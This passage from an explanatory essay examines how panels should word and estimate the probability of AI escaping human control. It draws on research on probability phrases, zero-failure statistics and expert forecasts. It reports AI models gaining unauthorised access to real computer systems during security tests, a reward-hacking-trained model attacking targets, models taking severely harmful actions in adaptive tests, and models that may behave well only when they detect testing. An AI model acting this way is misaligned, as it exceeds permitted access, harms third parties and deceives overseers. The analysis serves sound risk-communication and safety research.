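A panel on AI risk would need much wider ranges than these. The top of the unemployment range is 1.1 times the bottom, and the top of the hospital range is 3.4 times the bottom. The illustrative panel of twenty experts had a typical range of 0.3 to 8 per cent, where the top is about 27 times the bottom. People might react quite differently to a range that wide.

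Readers might also fail to notice how wide a range is. In the second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, some participants saw a range four times as wide as others did, yet the width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the figure was. The participants had nothing to compare the range with. A panel could give readers a comparison by adding that its best guess might easily be four times too low. This might reduce readers' trust in the figure, as it should when the figure has little evidence behind it.

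None of these experiments used a statement about AI, but testing one would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show a few thousand people the running example as "extremely unlikely", as "extremely unlikely (0–5%)" or as "about a 2 per cent chance", then ask what probability they think the writer meant and whether the government should fund the £1 billion programme. Researchers should also ask what people already thought about AI, because Wintle and colleagues note that people's readings of the IPCC's terms varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change.

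## What "unlikely" conveys about an event that has never happened

Probability words convey more than a number, so a panel could teach every reader what number "unlikely" stands for and still mislead them. In a prize lecture, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen described asking people about two imaginary economic forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of participants thought the forecaster who said "not quite certain" had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster was more right. Two-thirds chose the one who said "possible".

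Teigen calls this property directionality. A phrase's direction is whether it makes the reader think about the event happening or not happening. To find it, researchers ask people to finish a sentence. After "There is a chance of a flood, because", people usually give a reason for a flood, such as heavy rain. After "It is unlikely that there will be a flood, because", they usually give a reason against one, such as a dry year. Similarly, someone who reads that AI systems are "unlikely" to escape human control will probably think of the safeguards, while someone who reads that there is "a small chance" of an escape will probably think about how it could happen.

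The directionality of a probability phrase can change decisions. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes an experiment in which participants advised Marianne, a migraine patient considering a controversial treatment. Nearly all recommended the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help, although people take both phrases to mean about 30 to 35 per cent. Of those who saw only a number, 58 per cent recommended it.

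### Outcomes outside the data

People usually translate "unlikely" or "improbable" as 10 to 30 per cent. But when Teigen, Juanchich and Riege asked people which outcomes these words fit, in the five studies of *Improbable outcomes* (2013), they most often chose outcomes that had never occurred in the data they saw.

In one task, a sample of laptop batteries had lasted between 2.5 and 4.5 hours. Participants thought 5 or 6 hours was a better example of an "improbable" battery life than times that 10 per cent of the batteries had reached. They also thought an improbable exam grade was one nobody had yet received, rather than one a few students had received. In another task, participants read that climate experts considered a sea-level rise of 100 cm by 2100 "improbable", and inferred that the highest rise those experts expected was much lower.

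Teigen and colleagues suggest that people are thinking about causes, not counting cases, so they call a battery life improbable if nothing about the batteries seems able to produce it. A loss of control over AI is already outside the data. If a panel calls it "unlikely" because it puts the probability at 2 per cent, readers can easily misread the word as meaning that nothing could bring it about. They may also wrongly infer, as with the sea level, that the experts' worst case is something milder, such as an escaped model that its developer soon deletes.

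The battery and sea-level results concern quantities, whereas the event in the running example either happens or doesn't. Teigen argues that official scales of probability words work only for yes-or-no events like this. But AI failures also vary in severity, from a brief malfunction to human extinction, and "extremely costly" marks a point on that range. Some readers will probably take the claim to be about how bad things might get.

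People also choose words by how typical an outcome is. In a study of forecast highway costs, 79 per cent of participants said it was "likely" that the cost would fall in a narrow band in the middle of the distribution, although the probability of this was only 16 per cent. Few said the same about the highest or lowest costs, though each of these tails had the same probability. Readers may therefore expect any extreme AI failure to be called "unlikely", and learn little about its probability from the word.

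"Could" has a similar problem. When 100 batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people said a battery "can" last 3.5 hours, even if only 5 to 10 per cent lasted that long. The panel that followed the IPCC's procedure wrote that AI systems "could" come to operate outside anyone's control. A reader would probably take this to describe the worst case, however improbable.

### Hearing disagreement

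Climate scientists use "unlikely" for many outcomes that their models do produce. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight preregistered experiments, with 4,150 participants in total, to test what else readers infer from the word.

In the first two experiments, UK residents translated a phrase such as "unlikely" into a number and chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. They also imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist used the phrase when discussing a 3°C temperature rise, and judged whether the scientist agreed with the others. Finally, they looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose a value to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by…".

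| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | Chose a rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (301 people)** | | | | |
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
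| **Experiment 2 (481 people)** | | | | |
| Unlikely | 24% | 97% | 48% | 60% |
| There is a small possibility | 19% | 20% | 22% | 11% |

Participants in the second experiment thought "unlikely" meant a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility", yet they were more than five times as likely to use "unlikely" for a sea-level rise that none of the 200 models had produced. Misreading the graph does not explain this, because the 86 per cent who correctly answered three questions about it chose values that no model had produced as often as everyone else did.

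The debate setting may partly explain the results for disagreement. If a scientist in a debate says that a 3°C rise is unlikely, viewers might reasonably assume that somebody else has just predicted one. Juanchich and colleagues therefore used newspaper headlines in their third experiment. They asked participants how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree with the forecast and how far it relied on objective evidence. For a forecast of warming in Australia, "a small possibility" raised perceived agreement by 1.17 standard deviations compared with "unlikely", and perceived evidence by 0.77. For a forecast of lower rainfall in Africa, perceived agreement rose by only 0.21, and the difference in perceived evidence was not statistically significant.

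In the fifth experiment, each of the 802 participants read one statement about global warming reaching 3°C. The forecast was attributed to the IPCC, which exists to report what climate scientists agree on.

| Statement about 3°C of warming | Scientists out of 100 who would agree | Readers who said it drew attention to the warming happening | Reader's own concern, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
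| There is a small probability | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The effect remained when the IPCC was named, and knowing of the panel made no difference. As the last row shows, participants saw no more agreement behind "likely not" than behind "unlikely", so writing that a loss of control will "likely not" happen would not make a panel on AI sound more united.

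A sixth experiment suggests why the effect varies. It compared "unlikely" with "a small probability" in forecasts that UK temperatures would rise by more than 2.3°C if greenhouse gas emissions were low, or by more than 4.1°C on current trends. "Unlikely" lowered perceived agreement and evidence for the 2.3°C forecast, but did not significantly lower them for the 4.1°C forecast. Most participants already expected a rise of more than 2.3°C, so calling it unlikely contradicted what they believed. For forecasts of winter rain and snow, the wording did not significantly affect perceived agreement or evidence.

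This makes the result hard to transfer to AI. Readers who think most researchers are alarmed about AI may take "unlikely" as a sign that the writer disagrees with those researchers. For readers who think a loss of control is science fiction, "unlikely" fits what they already believe, and the experiment suggests that the choice of phrase would have little effect on how much agreement they see. Anyone testing this with claims about AI would need to ask readers about these beliefs first.

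### Warnings, worry and severity

In the fifth experiment, the choice between the two phrases did not significantly affect how concerned participants felt about climate change. One participant commented that the negative wording could cause alarm because it suggested the speaker was denying how serious the problem was.

In the sixth experiment, the researchers instead asked how far the statement aimed to raise concern and prompt action. Participants rated "a small probability" higher than "unlikely" for both temperature and rainfall. Juanchich and colleagues conclude that "unlikely" reduces concern, which goes further than these results support. Readers recognised "a small probability" as more of a warning, but there is no evidence that it worried them more.

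In 2011 the psychologists Adam Harris (not the Harris who criticized the IPCC's framework) and Adam Corner reported that people took the same probability phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a more severe event. Few outcomes are more severe than a permanent loss of control over AI, so readers might take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when it describes that outcome than when it describes light rain.

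One possible reason is that people expect others to soften bad news. Teigen notes that a doctor may tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when the doctor thinks it probably is, and that patients often recognise the understatement. An AI company that says its own model is "unlikely" to escape also has an incentive to soften the news, so a suspicious reader may assume the probability is higher than the company implies.

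"Unlikely" sounds dismissive even when people assign it a higher probability. In the second experiment, participants gave "unlikely" the higher probability but still used it mainly for things that never happened in the models. A minister could similarly take "unlikely" to mean 25 per cent, far more than a panel means, and still put the report aside because it sounds fanciful and disputed.

### Can the choice of wording be neutral?

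A panel that puts the running example at about 2 per cent could write either of these sentences:

> It is very unlikely that, by the end of 2030, AI systems will operate outside anyone's control and regaining control will be extremely costly or impossible.

> There is a very small probability that, by the end of 2030, AI systems will operate outside anyone's control and regaining control will be extremely costly or impossible.

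"Very unlikely" and "a very small probability" should convey about the same number. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, tested both phrases on 196 American workers and 198 British students and found no significant difference in the probabilities participants gave. In a separate test with sentences about an exam, "very unlikely" still directed attention more strongly to the event not happening. That difference was not significant between "exceptionally unlikely" and phrases such as "an exceptionally small chance", so a panel reporting a risk below 1 per cent might change readers' focus very little by switching between those wordings.

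They also tested decisions with a computer game in which 55 people from a university played landslide experts. Each player read 48 forecasts and decided after each one whether to evacuate the area. Players earned 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost 5 for a needless one. For staying put, they lost 50 points if there was a landslide and none otherwise.

| Result, as a share of all decisions | Negative wording, such as "unlikely" | Positive wording, such as "a small probability" |
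|---|---|---|
| Stayed put and a landslide happened | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated and no landslide happened | 17% | 31% |

Players made more mistakes with the positive wording but scored more points, because staying during a landslide lost 50 points and evacuating unnecessarily lost only 5. If *p* is the probability of a landslide, the expected score is 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*) for evacuating and −50*p* for staying. Evacuating is better when *p* is above 1/15, or about 7 per cent. The game used probabilities of 1, 10, 33 and 66 per cent, so evacuating was the better choice at every level except 1 per cent.

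The positive wording could have done harm if the penalties had been different. If the penalty for a needless evacuation had been 50 points instead of 5, evacuating would have been the better choice only when the probability was above about 42 per cent. The experiment shows that positive wording makes people more cautious, which helps when they would otherwise be too relaxed. An AI panel that chose positive wording to make a minister more cautious would be making part of the minister's decision, and whether high stakes justify that is a separate question.

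Juanchich and colleagues argue that the IPCC's negative terms conflict with its aim of not nudging readers. They are right that these terms aren't neutral, but neither are the positive ones. The 2025 paper recommends positive terms for low-probability outcomes that have scientific support, but accepts that "unlikely" can be the right word for a claim people can safely set aside, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. Researchers disagree about whether people can safely set aside a loss of control over AI, so each side has a reason to prefer its own wording.

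Whether wording sounds neutral also depends on what the reader has just heard. People tend to call a 30 per cent chance "unlikely" when someone has suggested 50 per cent, and "a chance" when someone has suggested 10. Readers who have been reading about a 10 per cent risk of extinction may find "a 2 per cent chance" of losing control reassuring, while readers who have never taken the idea seriously may see the same figure as a warning.

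Speakers may also choose their wording to protect their reputation. Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, report that when an "unlikely" event happens, people find the speaker less credible and less correct than one who gave a number. In the landslide study, participants also blamed forecasters less and trusted them more if they had used positive wording before a disaster. An expert who says there is "a small chance" of an AI failure is therefore fairly safe whether or not it happens, since a small chance is also consistent with the failure never occurring.

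A number avoids some of these problems, but most readers in the fifth experiment thought that even "10–33%" drew attention to the warming happening. Teigen advises communicators to phrase a message in more than one way, as in "likely, but far from certain". An AI panel could do the same:

> There is about a 2 per cent chance that, by the end of 2030, AI systems will operate outside anyone's control and regaining control will be extremely difficult or impossible. We therefore think this will probably not happen, but it is a real possibility.

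The panel should give its reasons for both halves, since readers will otherwise supply their own. If it also thinks the government should prepare for a loss of control, it can recommend that in a separate sentence, so a minister who disagrees can see and dispute it.

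## What a record without failures, and a failure in the laboratory, can show

People who doubt that AI systems will escape human control can point out that it has never happened, while those who worry about it can point to laboratory tests in which models have deceived users or disabled simulated oversight. A panel explaining its estimate of 2 per cent will probably cite both facts, so it needs to know how much each should affect the estimate.

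### Clean trials and the rule of three

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests of a model, and the model has the same chance *p* of failing each one. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the developer can rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate it cannot rule out is given by

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

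*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 3 per cent.

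With 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a million times, the clean record is compatible with 300 failures.

The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want drug companies to use the rule for some side effects that were discovered only after a drug went on sale, and this can make a side effect look more common than it is. If none of the 1,500 patients in a trial had the side effect, the limit is 1 in 500, even if the true rate is 1 in a million.

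A clean record is also weaker evidence if nobody looked very hard for failures. When a treatment is reported to have had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If a developer's checks would detect only half of all failures, 10,000 apparently clean tests give an upper limit on the failure rate of 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000.

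The rule also illustrates how much testing it takes to show that failures are very rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability people require of critical software is often at or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they recalled that a requirement of less than one failure per billion hours for some safety-critical systems had prompted the paper. Supporting that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

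A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. If every failure rate is initially treated as equally probable, and the software then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without failures, the chance of a second such year is therefore only one half. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that an international safety standard, IEC 61508, acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability by statistical testing. Engineers who need such reliability also have to argue from the design, as they do in safety cases.

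### Four years without a loss of control

The running example has no trials to count, so people tend to count years instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in the four years since, nobody has recorded a loss of control like the one in the example.

Laplace's rule, which gave the probabilities for the unknown coin, puts the chance of the event in the fifth year at (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 1 in 6. Jeffreys's prior, also a common starting point, adds half an event and half a clean year to the record instead of one of each, which gives 0.5/5, or 1 in 10. Both are meant to express ignorance, yet the first answer is two-thirds larger than the second. The last row of the table shows someone who began with an estimate of 1 per cent a year, held as firmly as if it came from a century of records.

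| Starting assumption | Chance in the fifth year | Chance in the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 17% | 44% |
| Jeffreys's prior | 10% | 28% |
| About 1% a year, fairly firmly held | 0.96% | 3.7% |

Nearly all the difference comes from the starting assumption. The person in the last row would have said 3.9 per cent for a four-year period before seeing any of the record, so four years without a failure lowered the estimate by only 0.2 percentage points. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Someone who counts from 1956, when the field of AI got its name, has 70 years without a failure, and Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 72 chance of a failure in the next year.

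Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should put what they know into the prior, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting advice. They also warn that an upper limit chosen out of caution can backfire when somebody uses it in a later calculation. For example, four years without a failure rule out only annual probabilities above 53 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three doesn't work for so few trials.) If a minister treated 53 per cent as the actual risk, a programme that halved the chance of a £50 billion disaster would seem to be worth over £13 billion a year.

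Four years without a failure had a 96 per cent chance of happening if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and a 66 per cent chance if it is 10 per cent, so the record favours the lower figure by a factor of about 1.5. That is a fair reason to lower a high estimate slightly, but not to dismiss the risk.

### Why the calculation breaks down for AI

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the cases people care about. If ten thousand tests are rewordings of 50 scenarios, they could provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials, and the limit would be closer to 6 per cent than to 3 in 10,000. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a clean record for one model is only indirect evidence about its successor. The running example mostly concerns systems that don't exist yet.

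Tests also differ from ordinary use, and the most troublesome difference is that some models can recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, even a million tests without a failure are no evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

Navaie suggests that an apparent pass may be evidence that a model is deceiving its testers. This is true only in a limited sense. Suppose that a trustworthy model and a deceptive one would each pass a test 99 per cent of the time, and an openly disobedient one would pass half the time. A pass makes open disobedience less probable and the other two possibilities more probable, but it doesn't change the odds between those two. A pass would favour deception over trustworthiness only if deceptive models passed more often than trustworthy ones. So the right conclusion is usually that the test can't distinguish deceptive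 models from trustworthy ones, and that a test that can do so is needed.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test can be informative even if the model passes. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this variation to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

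For each query, they measured the probability of the unwanted response. They then looked at the ten queries with the highest probabilities and at how the highest probability grew with the number of queries. If *p* is the highest probability among *n* queries, they found that −ln *p* tends to fall by a constant factor each time *n* is multiplied by ten. In the invented example below, that factor is two-thirds.

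| Number of queries | Highest chance of failure on any one query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

A developer who had asked each of the 1,000 queries once might well have seen no failures. The rule of three would then have given an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the average failure rate, but it would not have shown that some queries were far more dangerous than others.

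When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts of whether a model would give out dangerous chemical or biological information were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all their sample sizes, the method's forecasts of this kind were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from the model's typical behaviour. This improvement is useful because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

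The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 sets of background instructions. The forecasts had a smaller advantage over the simpler method here. On the questions where no set of instructions in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. A model's choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

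The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. Their largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of their samples, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day. The method suits failures that a single response can cause. It can't produce a figure for loss of control, the running example, because nobody can sample a loss of control a thousand times and measure how close each attempt came.

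### What different observations support

"Researchers have seen an AI do this" can describe very different events, and each justifies a different claim.

| What has happened | What an author can claim |
|---|---|
| Theorists have argued that the behaviour would arise | It could happen if their assumptions hold |
| Researchers trained a model to behave this way | A model can learn the behaviour, and this is what it looks like |
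| A model did it in a test built to bring it out | Some models do it under these conditions, at this rate |
| A model did it in a test with another purpose | It can arise when nobody is trying to produce it |
| A model did it in ordinary use | It happens in practice, at a rate that depends on how many uses somebody has checked |

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) after some of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In one follow-up experiment, researchers simulated a cyberattack that another company's models had carried out. A model they had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring attacked the simulated target in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models they tested attacked it. A writer could fairly say that a certain kind of training can produce this behaviour, but it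 would be badly misleading to write that "AI models attack other companies in 38 per cent of tests".

In another simulation, an automated tester tried to draw out bad behaviour by adapting the situation to the model's responses. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Anthropic cautions that a fixed test would probably give lower rates, and that it doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in practice. The comparison between models is more informative than any of the percentages, although Anthropic is also wary of using the test to rank them precisely.

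### Lessons from a chimpanzee

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that researchers have often claimed more than such tests can support. The paper is about "scheming", which means an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers don't want. It compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

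A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded every session, counted Nim's signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it and that Nim's longest utterance was 16 signs asking for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after these findings.

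Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming. Much of it relies on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that an online worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing, because the model couldn't.

Many studies also lack a proper comparison. If researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working, they may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavered just as much, the shutdown result might show only that models handle contradictions badly.

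They add that researchers lack an agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models with words such as "pretending" that imply human beliefs and desires. A model may act out scheming without intending it, just as an actor can play a gangster without being a criminal. They recommend that researchers count how often a behaviour occurs, include control conditions, and be careful with words like "pretending". They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

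One reply that Summerfield and colleagues anticipate is that anecdotes are enough when the concern is the worst case. In one deception study, researchers made a similar point when they called their single example an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how often the behavior would occur. One good example does refute the claim that models never do something. Summerfield and colleagues are also right that it can't distinguish a lasting tendency from a fluke, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. An author with one example should therefore write that a model "can" do something and avoid "tends to".

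Another reply is that AI keeps improving, while chimpanzees did not. Summerfield and colleagues concede this, and also that waiting to run every control condition could make a study obsolete before it is published. They still think the field has favoured speed too much.

The dessert comparison also has a limit. If a model ignores a shutdown command because contradictory instructions confuse it, knowing this helps in predicting when the behaviour will recur and in fixing it, but the operator still has a system that did not shut down. The objections to contrived scenarios also apply less strongly to failures that nobody set out to produce, some of which have occurred since the paper appeared.

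### Rewording a claim after part of it has happened

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to break into a fictional target as an exercise. They had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

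In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. It now concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. Summerfield and colleagues had warned against much the same mistake.

In a controlled comparison, researchers replayed part of one incident many times and altered what the model saw. The model acted against the real target in about 69 per cent of unaltered replays, and adding evidence that the target was a real business made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and a firmer instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An author can therefore say that this model's behaviour depended much more on signs of permission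 than on signs that the target was real.

Neither the recorded incidents nor the simulation gives the probability of a break-in during ordinary use. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. Its later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found seven, or about 1 in 69 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, so in most of the others the model probably had no opportunity to break in. In the simulation that produced the 82 per cent figure, by contrast, the tester was trying to create the opportunity. An author who quotes any of these figures should say what it is a fraction of.

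Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted limits. The rule of three would not have bounded the failure rate in that situation, however many audits the models had passed. The first search for incidents also missed a whole set of transcripts, so the fourth incident went unnoticed until August.

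METR (2026) worded its own clean record more carefully that month, writing that it had done an initial scan of its evaluations and "currently" had no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. Readers can tell from this that METR had looked and that its answer might change. They would have learned more if METR had also said how many runs it scanned and what the scan could detect.

Before these incidents, a panel could have written that AI models had disabled oversight in simulations, and left it there. It now needs something like this:

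In 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Each incident involved one model working on the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. We know of no case in which AI systems have operated outside anyone's control and regaining control was extremely difficult or impossible.

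The wrong connection doesn't explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

The panel should also say whether the incidents changed its estimate. Suppose its members think incidents like these had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if AI is heading for a loss of control by the end of 2030, and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. The incidents then multiply the odds of a loss of control by 1.5, which raises an estimate of 2 per cent to about 3 per cent. Anyone whose estimate was low because they believed models misbehave only in contrived tests should raise it by more.

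## Whether expert probabilities for unseen failures can be trusted

Raising an estimate from 2 per cent to 3 after a security incident makes sense only if the original 2 per cent had a sound basis. For a failure that nobody has seen, that first estimate usually comes from experts. Several large panels have published probabilities for AI catastrophes, and their answers differ enormously.

### What the panels have said

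In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to improve predictions, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over a year or two. They spent four months writing forecasts and trying to persuade each other, and those who persuaded others earned money.

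The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median forecasts up to 2100 for all causes combined. The median chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, was 20 per cent among experts and 9 per cent among superforecasters. For human extinction, the medians were 6 per cent and 1 per cent. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the medians for AI-caused catastrophe as 12 per cent among experts and 2 per cent among superforecasters, and for AI-caused extinction as 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent.

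Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that few participants changed their minds. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as good Bayesians would, but less so if the participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

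In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed this up with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median "concerned" participant began with a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the median sceptic with 0.10 per cent, which is the 250-fold gap that Lohn discusses. By the end the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent, still about a 167-fold gap.

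The organisers picked these people because they disagreed, so the 250-fold gap is weak evidence of how far AI experts disagree in general. The usual explanations for such a gap helped little. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar probabilities, 40 and 30 per cent, that AI would do severe harm to humanity at some point in the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

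They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

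| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 and the median member of the public 35.

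*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, appeared in the same month and gives a very different impression. Its experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The estimate for AI misalignment, the category closest to the running example, was about 17 per cent.

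### Two panels that seem to contradict each other

The forecasting panel's experts thought that if the smaller disaster happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability for 2031:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15

One panel implies about a 15 per cent chance of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The other gives a 21.5 per cent chance, over a slightly shorter period, of a catastrophe, such as one that kills a million people or costs $100 billion. That figure covers only one of 24 risks. Any disaster that kills a million people also kills 50, so on deaths and money alone the second figure should be lower than the first.

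Adding the other risks makes the contradiction worse. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns against this calculation because the experts did not estimate the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. But even if every other catastrophe happened only alongside the most probable one, the chance of at least one would be 21.5 per cent.

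Some of the gap could come from the arithmetic, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of the event by 2050 at 90, 60 and 20 per cent, and the chance that it happens by 2031, if it happens at all, at 10, 25 and 50 per cent respectively. The medians are 60 and 25 per cent, which multiply to 15 per cent. Multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9, 15 and 10 per cent, with a median of 10. Pairing the same answers differently could raise that median above 20 per cent. That would be enough to reconcile the forecasting panel with one of the Delphi risks, but not with 18 of them.

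The two groups' different definitions of catastrophe probably explain more of the gap between their estimates. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows that the Delphi study counted outcomes such as authoritarian lock-in, a total surveillance state and a "global breakdown of truth and trust" as catastrophic. Experts used the highest severity level that applied, so someone who expected AI to entrench a dictatorship could report a catastrophe even if nobody died and no money was lost. The forecasting panel's question would not have counted that outcome.

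The forecasting panel's question was also about a single event, whereas losses in the Delphi study could build up gradually. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five such years would pass $100 billion without any single disaster, although AI was involved in only some of those crimes. This difference helps explain why environmental harm and inequality were among the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent even with extra precautions. It is a weaker explanation for the 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, since most people would presumably imagine a catastrophe of that kind as a single event.

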